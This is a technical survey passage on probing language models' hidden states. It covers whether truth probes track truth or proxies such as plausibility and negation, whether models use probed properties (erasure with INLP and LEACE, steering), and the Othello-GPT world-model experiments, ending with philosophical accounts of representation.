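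*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models' hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt, such as the question's category. On obscure questions they did 2.5 points worse, and all these differences were within the noise. The paper contrasts correctness with whether a model refuses to answer or makes something up. The model's computation determines which it does, so its late hidden states must encode this. Correctness also depends on facts outside the model, and if a model has learned a falsehood, its hidden state may contain nothing that marks the answer as wrong.

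## Does a truth probe detect truth?

A probe can separate true statements from false ones without detecting truth if some other property matches the labels. One such property is how often people make a claim. Researchers often create false statements by replacing part of a true one with a random wrong value, which gives claims like "Tripoli is a city in Peru" that hardly anyone would make.

Suppose people commonly make 450 of a dataset's 500 true statements and 25 of its 500 false ones. A probe that detects only whether a statement is common would classify 450 true and 475 false statements correctly, an accuracy of 92.5%. Testing it on a new topic wouldn't expose the problem, because people rarely repeat random errors on any topic. But the probe would label "People use only 10% of their brains" as true and "Scandium has atomic number 21" as false.

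Other properties can also stand in for truth, or for the correctness of a model's own answers:

| Property | Why it can match the labels | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Random false statements are often absurd | False statements that the model finds as likely as true ones |
| Topic | Some topics may have more true statements than others | A topic left out of training |
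| Negation | Without "not", a statement is true if its parts belong together | Negated statements |
| Difficulty of the question | Models usually get easy questions right | Right and wrong answers to the same question |
| Recall | Models are right more often when they recall something about the subject | Errors that come from recalled associations |

### Why labels can't single out truth

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that labelled data can never rule out all of these alternatives. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear, which excludes claims like "France is hexagonal". Among the remaining statements, truth almost coincides with "true and easy to verify online", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by scientists". A probe for any of these properties would score about as well as a probe for truth. Choosing different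 statements can rule out some alternatives, but ruling out all of them would require statements that nobody can label with confidence.

Wrong labels can make a probe that detects something other than truth score higher than one that detects truth. For example, one widely used dataset labels the claim that humans have five senses as true. Many people believe this, but it is doubtful. A probe for common belief would match that label, but a probe for truth might not.

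Contrast-consistent search avoids labels, but requiring the probabilities of a statement $x$ and its negation to add up to one doesn't single out truth either. For any property $P$, such as being commonly believed,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

A probe for "true and commonly believed" therefore meets the consistency condition as well as a probe for truth does.

### Negated statements

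Levinstein and Herrmann also rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes for LLaMA 30B, using the state at the last word of each statement. The state at the full stop gave similar results in early tests. They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges cover three late layers.

| Topic | Ordinary statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, with negations from the other topic in training |
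|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Accuracy well below 50% suggests that the probe relied on a feature whose correlation with truth reverses under negation. This can happen in a toy example where a state has one coordinate for truth (+1 or −1) and a stronger one for whether the names belong together (+2 or −2).

| Statement | State |
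|---|---|
| Tripoli is a city in Libya | (+1, +2) |
| Tripoli is a city in Peru | (−1, −2) |
| Tripoli is not a city in Libya | (−1, +2) |
| Tripoli is not a city in Peru | (+1, −2) |

If we use only the two statements without "not", the difference of means gives the weights (2, 4). The score for "Tripoli is not a city in Peru" is 2 − 8 = −6, so the probe labels this true statement false. If we use all four statements, the weights are (2, 0) and the probe labels every one correctly.

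Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negations in training would probably give better probes. In their test on scientific facts, only 550 of more than 16,000 training statements (about 3%) had negations. Later results support this. For example, Marks and Tegmark's probes succeeded on negated translations after training that included negations. Orgad and colleagues also credit Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) with showing that more varied training data helps truth probes transfer.

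So the failure on negations came at least partly from the training data. The successful transfer is also evidence against the probe detecting what is commonly said, since few people say that Paris is not in Japan. The probe could still be detecting what is commonly believed, because almost everyone would agree with that statement.

Contrast-consistent search did no better in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests. Its accuracy was 50% to 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for ordinary statements and 0.035 for negated ones, so it was mostly detecting "not". The method subtracts each group's average state to prevent this, but that removes only the difference between the averages, and the MLP probe they reported results for can detect other differences between the groups.

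Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, identify three flawed assumptions in earlier methods. They instead propose a probe with more than two classes, so it doesn't have to label every statement true or false.

### More plausible falsehoods

Azaria and Mitchell's data included absurd statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio and colleagues replaced these with more plausible ones. They used perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a text:

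1. For each true statement, they put every alternative value from the dataset into the same sentence and measured the perplexity of each version.
2. They dropped the fact if the true version was not among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, since the model probably didn't know it.
3. They kept only false versions whose perplexity was less than 10% above that of the true one, and picked one at random, favouring those the model found most likely.

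The model often found the resulting false statements more likely than the true ones. A probe that relied on plausibility alone should therefore have done no better than guessing. Yet probes trained on the original data still averaged 74% on the new statements in a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, compared with 83% on the original ones. The drop varied by topic. Accuracy fell only from 92% to 89% for cities, but from 79% to 58% for animals, where plausibility had apparently been doing much of the work. (There were only 116 new statements about animals.)

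The probes did much worse on text the model wrote itself. Servedio and colleagues had each model answer each trivia question ten times and kept the questions it got right about half the time. They trained probes on answers to questions from all but one of the quiz websites and tested them on the remaining one. Average accuracy was 56% to 59% for Llama 2 7B and 56% to 58% for OPT-6.7B, depending on the layer.

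In this test, right and wrong answers came from the same questions, so the probe could not use a question's difficulty to tell them apart. The low scores may partly reflect the choice of questions, since these were the ones the models answered least consistently. But the scores still suggest that a probe's success on statements from a database is a poor guide to how well it would detect a model's own mistakes.

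### Exact answer tokens and transfer between tasks

Choosing a better token position to probe improves error detection. Orgad and colleagues let models answer freely and probed the states throughout each reply. The AUROC for detecting errors was highest at the exact answer tokens.

| Position or baseline | Mistral-7B-Instruct, trivia | Mistral-7B-Instruct, maths | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
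| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Lowest output score among the answer tokens, no probe | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

The model has not yet written an answer at the end of the question, so the probe's success there must come from information about the question and how likely the model is to answer it correctly.

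Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of transfer because they counted a reversed signal as a success, so no score could fall below 0.5. The transferred probes rarely beat the model's output scores, which are a fairer baseline. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as from one factual-recall dataset to another or from one common-sense dataset to another. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness rather than a universal one.

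Armstrong and colleagues looked for a geometric explanation in the earlier version of their paper. In two small models, the correctness directions for school science, biology and common misconceptions were almost at right angles to one another, with cosine similarities below 0.15. The science direction worked on related school subjects but not on misconceptions. However, the angles can't fully explain this pattern, because the science and biology directions were also nearly at right angles.

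A probe may also stop working within a single conversation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) cites a February 2026 paper on how linear representations can change dramatically over a conversation. A direction found using isolated statements may therefore no longer separate true statements from false ones many turns later, and testing the probe on single sentences would not reveal this.

### Errors that look like recall

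The names "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in text. This association can help a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but it can also lead to the wrong answer for "Barack Obama was born in the city of". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes can distinguish such errors from correct answers.

The researchers collected Llama-3-8B's answers to 12,293 prompts, of which 3,506 were correct. To sort the wrong ones, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They counted a wrong answer as an associated error if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and found 1,406 of these. The other 7,381 errors depended less on the subject, as when a model guesses "Portland" as the birthplace of someone it has no information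 about.

They then trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers, using the last layer's state at the end of the prompt. The table gives AUROC.

| Model and method | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, probe | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B, answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B, probe | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, answer probability | 0.46 | 0.89 |

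Cheang and colleagues conclude that the states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. Consistent with this, the states for unassociated errors at layer 25 of Llama-3-8B had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, probably because little information about the subject had reached them and they mostly reflected the wording of the prompt. The average was about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, and the states for these two groups largely overlapped.

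Sorting the errors this way guarantees some of the difference, because an associated error is by definition one that depends on attention to the subject. But changing the states at the subject or the last token also affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways, which the sorting doesn't guarantee. The probes still did better than chance on associated errors, and they might have done better at the exact answer tokens.

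A detector will therefore score better when tested mainly on obscure people than on famous ones. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were other errors, compared with 14% and 34% among the most viewed.

Results from Orgad and colleagues suggest the same thing. They sampled 30 answers to each question and trained probes to recognise different patterns in the answers. The probes were good at recognising questions to which the model gave many different answers (AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at recognising those to which it kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67).

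But their correctness probe also detected information about individual answers. Using it to choose among the 30 samples raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions on which the model had shown no preference for the right answer. A signal that reflected only question difficulty could not produce this gain.

### Can another model's states do as well?

If a probe mainly detects easy questions, it should work about as well on the states of a different model that processes the same question. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They recorded each model's state at the last token of a question, before any answer, and trained linear probes to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. One probe used that model's own states, and others used the states of the other two models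 or of a text-embedding model. The advantage of a model's own states is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{best other}}$$

averaged over layers. There were three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. The table gives the range of $\Delta$ across each group.

| Model that answers | Facts, all questions | Facts, disagreements | Maths, all questions | Maths, disagreements |
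|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 to +0.021 | +0.023 to +0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 to +0.002 | +0.018 to +0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to +0.012 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | +0.015 to +0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

With all questions taken together, Gemma was the only model whose own states had an advantage in predicting its success, and only on factual questions. Gemma's states were also usually the best for predicting the other models' success, so they may simply represent questions better.

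However, agreement between the models could hide information each has about itself. On factual questions, two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a probe that perfectly predicted Gemma's success would also predict Llama's correctly about 80% of the time, without any access to Llama. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could then have learned to predict the opposite of the other model's result.

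On these disagreements, a model's own states did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, and the advantage was statistically significant each time. MLP probes gave the same pattern. In mathematics there was still no consistent advantage. The difficulty of a mathematics problem seems to depend on its structure, which any of the models can represent, while success on a factual question depends partly on what a particular model has learned.

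Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%, measured as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, $\Delta / (1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{best other}})$. For Gemma on TriviaQA, an advantage of 0.034 is 6.8% of that distance, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best other model's states and 0.53 for Gemma's own. Both are poor, as expected for questions on which the models differ.

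The test may also exaggerate the advantage. When the models disagree, any information in the other model's state about its own success points to the wrong answer. But this can happen only if states contain such model-specific information, so the result is still evidence that they do.

The advantage was close to zero in early layers, appeared between 25% and 40% of the way through the models, and grew in later layers. This is consistent with factual recall, which also builds up over the layers.

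Much of the remaining signal seems to come from how familiar a question's subject is. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with "This text discusses" followed by a list of the question's names and nouns. On the three factual datasets, probes on the resulting states kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' improvement over guessing. On GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they did no better than guessing, since words like "savings account" reveal little about how hard a calculation is.

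### What each side can still claim

The best evidence that probes detect truth comes from simple statements supplied by researchers. Plausibility, topic or the word "not" can't fully explain those results. Some signal also remains in models' own answers after controlling for question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that early hidden states predicted success across questions little better than question difficulty alone, but could still separate a right from a wrong answer to the same question.

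*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a test in which a model judged statements about where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. The wrong positions were correct answers to other problems, so a statement alone gave no clue to whether it was true. For short paths, the probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for a score based on the model's output. For paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, so the probe found almost nothing when the model hadn't worked out the answer.

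Sceptics can point out that, on ordinary generated answers in the same paper, ten features of the visible text matched or beat the hidden-state probes. Grading answers with simple rules also created a false signal that persisted when researchers tested the probes on new data. Difficulty alone can also predict correctness. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the rate of correct answers was 62.2%, 33.3% or 19.5% depending on the category of question, so a predictor that used only the category would do fairly well. None of these experiments separates truth from what most people believe.

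Levinstein and Herrmann argue that keeping track of what is true could help a language model predict text, so they don't conclude from the failures that models lack beliefs. They say experiments will have to show whether models do keep track of truth. But even a perfectly accurate probe would not prove that it had found a model's beliefs. They give the example of someone who forecasts share prices accurately by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them or act on them when he buys shares.

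## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can recover a property that plays no part in the model's output.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created such cases deliberately. They trained networks on natural language inference, where a model receives two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In some training sets, one grammatical property never varied; for example, every main verb was in the past tense, so recording tense could not help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of ordinary sentence pairs. The table gives probe accuracy for an LSTM that averages its states over the sentence. Guessing scores 50%.

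| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probes could not succeed by memorising words, because the relevant verbs and nouns in the test sentences did not occur in the probes' training data. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. With random initial embeddings, accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, but it was still almost the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

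In a simpler experiment, a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings, where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Networks with smaller states did the task equally well but retained less information about the "c", so spare capacity seems to let irrelevant information survive. These networks were not transformers, but a transformer should be even less likely to discard information, since each layer only adds to the residual stream.

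### Removing a property

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it and see what changes:

1. Train a linear probe on the states, which gives a vector of weights $w$.
2. Remove the part of each state that lies along $w$.
3. Let the model continue from the altered states and compare its predictions with the original ones.

The second step is a projection:

$$r' = r - \frac{w \cdot r}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

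After the projection, $w \cdot r' = 0$ for every text, so the probe gives them all the same score. In the toy example with "key" or "keys" and "cabinet" or "cabinets", the difference of means gave the weights (1.13, 0). Projecting out that direction changes the state for "The keys to the cabinet" from (0.36, −1) to (0, −1). The state for "The key to the cabinet" also becomes (0, −1), so nothing can tell the two states apart.

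If the probe is less exact, projecting out its direction leaves some of the difference between singular and plural states. With the logistic regression weights from the same example, (4, 0.2), the averages would still differ by about 0.06, which a new probe could detect. Iterative nullspace projection therefore trains a new probe on the altered states, projects out its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label.

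Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this method to BERT's last layer in *Amnesic Probing* and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word at each position. The input sentences included the word to be predicted, so BERT's accuracy was 94% before they removed anything. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Words right, random directions | Words right, property removed |
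|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than always guessing the most common answer, which would score about 59%. Yet BERT predicted words slightly better without this information. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with importance for word prediction (about 0.09).

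Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, and the number of directions removed varied widely. BERT's states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything in them. Most of the damage in the first row therefore can't be due to grammatical relations in particular. The comparison with random directions is much more informative for the 12 part-of-speech tags, where removing the property lowered the score by 28 points more than removing random directions did.

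How much a linguistic property matters to the model's predictions also depends on the layer and the word. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers, although the effect was small for phrase starts. Removing part-of-speech information from the last layer cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Without this information, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence.

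### Erasing a property exactly

*LEACE* (2023) introduces a formula that edits hidden states in one step so that linear probes can no longer read a chosen property. It relies on a theorem that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess exactly when the average state is the same for every label. The theorem holds for any convex loss, including that of logistic regression. A linear probe's average score over the states with a given label equals its score for the average of those states. If that average state is the same for every label, the probe's average score is too, and with a convex loss, variation around that score cannot lower the expected loss.

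For two labels, let $\Delta$ be the difference between their average states, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the states. When $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the smallest change that makes the averages equal is

$$r' = r - \frac{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu)}{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta}\,\Delta$$

The fraction measures how far a state lies towards one label, allowing for correlations between coordinates. The formula then moves the state back by that amount along $\Delta$. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to projecting out the difference of means when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

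The choice of removal method can change the conclusion. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, the exact formula removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360, yet a probe could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. Iterative projection harmed word prediction most at layer 6, while the exact formula harmed it most at layer 11. The layer 6 result may therefore reflect the loss of hundreds of dimensions rather than the loss of part-of-speech information.

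The exact method can also erase a property at every layer of a GPT-type model. Erasing parts of speech raised the loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no effect. A less precise method raised the loss to 3.24, so using it alone would have led researchers to overestimate how much the model relies on parts of speech.

In Pythia 12B, even the exact method raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 that a predictor using only token frequencies would score. Losing only part-of-speech information should not make the model worse than that predictor, so the erasure probably disrupted other computations too.

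### What removal can miss

Removing one property should ideally leave everything else intact. Elazar and colleagues tested this by giving BERT the correct labels back as extra input and retraining only its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other useful content.

Conversely, information can survive erasure in a form that linear probes miss. In the toy example, the average state is the same whether or not the two nouns match in number. Using the exact formula to erase that property would therefore change nothing, and an MLP probe could still recover it perfectly. *LEACE* suggests that removing every nonlinear trace without destroying other content may be impossible in practice unless researchers know how the data arose.

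Even a linear score can retain some information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose three texts with one label score 1, 1 and −2, and three with the other label all score 0. Both averages are zero, but the text with the first label scores higher in six of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

Later layers can also recover information that researchers remove from earlier ones. After Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. The later layers may have recovered the part of speech from the word's identity.

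In a GPT-type model, the same thing can happen through attention. Removing "plural" from the state at "cabinet" doesn't remove it from the state at "keys". In Pythia-1B, the head that copies subject number is in the fourteenth layer, so an edit at "cabinet" in layer 5 should have little effect on the verb. If removing a property doesn't change the output, the model may still depend on that property at another position or layer.

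### Moving a state along the direction

Instead of removing a property, researchers can try to change its value. They add a multiple of the probe's direction to the state:

$$r' = r + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the change. If a model uses the direction to choose the verb, subtracting enough of it at "cabinet" should change the prediction from "are" to "is". In the toy example, subtracting 0.72 from the first coordinate changes the state from (0.36, −1) to (−0.36, −1). Causal tracing replaces a whole state, whereas this edit changes the state along only one direction.

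*MidSteer* connects such a switch to erasure. An eraser reduces the covariance between the states and the labels to zero, while a switch reverses its sign. In the two-label formula, subtracting the last term twice reverses the sign.

A successful switch is better evidence of use than a drop in accuracy. Almost any damage can make a model predict worse, but damage is unlikely to turn "are" into "is" while leaving the model's choice of verb and tense unchanged. The edits to subject number in Pythia-1B and Gemma 2B passed this test. An edit should also keep the state within the range that ordinary texts produce, because a very large $\alpha$ may affect the output in a way that no natural state would.

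### The Othello experiments

The best-known test of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer GPT-type model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token stood for the square of one move, and the model received neither the rules nor the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether the model had memorised games, they trained another after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four opening moves. The second model's top prediction was still illegal just 0.02%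 of the time.

The final-token state has to combine many earlier tokens to encode the board, because a disc can change colour several times after a player places it. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. MLP probes got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, but about 26% wrong on an untrained model, so Li and colleagues concluded that the trained model encoded the board nonlinearly.

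They then tested whether the model used it. For one square at a time, they adjusted the last token's state until the MLP probe gave a different answer:

$$r' = r - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(g(r), B')}{\partial r}$$

Here $g$ is the probe, $B'$ the altered board and $\mathcal{L}$ the probe's loss. After a single edit, the next layer partly restored the original board, so the edit was repeated at each layer from the fourth to the last.

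The test compared the model's top $N$ predictions with the $N$ legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves and missing legal ones as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for boards that no legal game could produce. The model had never encountered such boards in training, so it must have applied something like the rules to the edited board.

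*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the model does encode the board linearly. Labelling each disc "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours", instead of black or white, raised the accuracy of linear probes from at most 75% to 91% in the earliest layer and more than 99% in later ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that such probes work even on a one-layer version of the model.

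The relabelling fits the model's task because Othello's rules are the same for both players, so finding a legal move doesn't require knowing which player is black. Some of the model's attention heads attend only to one player's moves, alternating between odd and even positions as the turn changes.

Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by adding a probe's direction at each layer, without the repeated adjustments that the MLP probe required. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Removing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73. The linear probes had therefore found directions that the model uses to choose moves.

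However, the board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and more often towards the end. By then, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Changing the board after move 30 still changed the predicted moves as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has more than one way to find legal moves.

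### One direction, four effects

The Othello directions behave much as a label like "mine" suggests. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed language-model directions whose behaviour fits their labels less well.

In an experiment published in November 2026, Hewitt trained a single steering vector, which changes a model's behaviour when added to its hidden states. The vector steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. In another experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model towards one task, and their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

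These results contradict the common assumptions that a larger multiple of a vector means more of the same concept and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. If both held, adding a "plural" vector and a "past tense" vector would make "were" more likely, and doubling the plural vector would only strengthen the preference for plural verbs.

Hewitt optimised the vectors to produce these effects, so they may not resemble directions that a model uses naturally. Hewitt replies that a difference of means is not obviously more natural, and that trained vectors steer models better. Hewitt also asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. This is reasonable, but the experiments show that such directions exist without showing how common they are. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly, and the Othello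 edits are good evidence that some do in a small model.

The results matter more for steering than for probing. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier proposal that separates whether a linear probe can measure a concept from whether adding a vector can change it. A probe for "plural" can be accurate on ordinary texts even if later layers respond to that direction in a complicated way, but the label "plural" then describes only what the probe measures. Before using the label to describe the direction's effect on the model, researchers have to add the direction at several strengths, combine it with other edits, and check for effects on unrelated outputs. Even then, the label applies only within the range they tested.

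### What it takes to represent something

Whether Othello-GPT "represents" the board depends on what "represents" means. By the weakest standard, a state represents whatever a probe can decode from it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing to a long tradition in philosophy that explains representation as carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. Othello-GPT meets this standard. But its state almost certainly also determines whether an even number of the moves were on the left half of the board, and nobody would say that it represents this.

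In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) uses a street map of Toronto to illustrate the problem. The map carries information about which inks the printer had available, but it represents the streets, because people use it to find them.

Requiring the property to be easy to decode rules out many irrelevant properties, but whether the Othello model meets this requirement depends on how the researcher labels the discs. Judged by linear probes, the model represents them as "mine" and "yours" but not as black and white. In a hypothetical example from Nanda and colleagues, a model that computes gravity encodes the square of a distance, which could be called a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of its square. Ease of decoding also can't establish that a model uses a property, since the networks trained only on past-tense sentences still encoded tense.

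A stricter standard requires the model to use the information. Othello-GPT meets it, because editing the board in its hidden states changes its predicted moves to match. The probe doesn't have to be linear, since edits based on MLP probes for colour worked almost as well as edits based on linear probes for ownership. Late in a game, however, the model seems to find some moves without the full board, although the board still influences its predictions.

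In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding holds that a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the state can be wrong about the property. The last requirement is there because researchers want representations to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Harding imagines BERT wrongly judging "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if a state can misrepresent a word and later layers then process the word according to the mistake. Harding proposes testing for use by removing information from the state, and testing for misrepresentation by modifying or correcting that information.

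The Othello edits show that the model can misrepresent the board in this sense. When its hidden state is edited to encode the wrong board, it predicts moves that are legal on that board but may be illegal in the actual game. It is less clear whether this explains the model's errors without edits. Late in a game, the board that the probes decode often contains mistakes even when the predicted moves are correct. The original model also makes too few illegal moves to test the explanation well. A version that Li and colleagues trained on championship games would be better, because it predicts an illegal move 5.17% of the time. One could check whether its illegal moves would be legal on the board that the probe decodes, and whether correcting that board also corrects the move.

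On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The account doesn't require misrepresentation. Yetman also argues against defining representation by success, since someone who consistently holds a map the wrong way round will keep getting lost but is still using a map. Othello-GPT appears to meet all four conditions, at least for most of the game.

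In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues ran an experiment on subject number that came close to Harding's test of correction. Their probe was less accurate on sentences where the LSTM preferred the wrong verb form, which suggests that some of the model's errors came from states that encoded the wrong number. They then used the probe's gradients to push the states towards the correct number. As Belinkov describes, this made the model better at subject-verb agreement and had only a small effect on its predictions for ordinary text.
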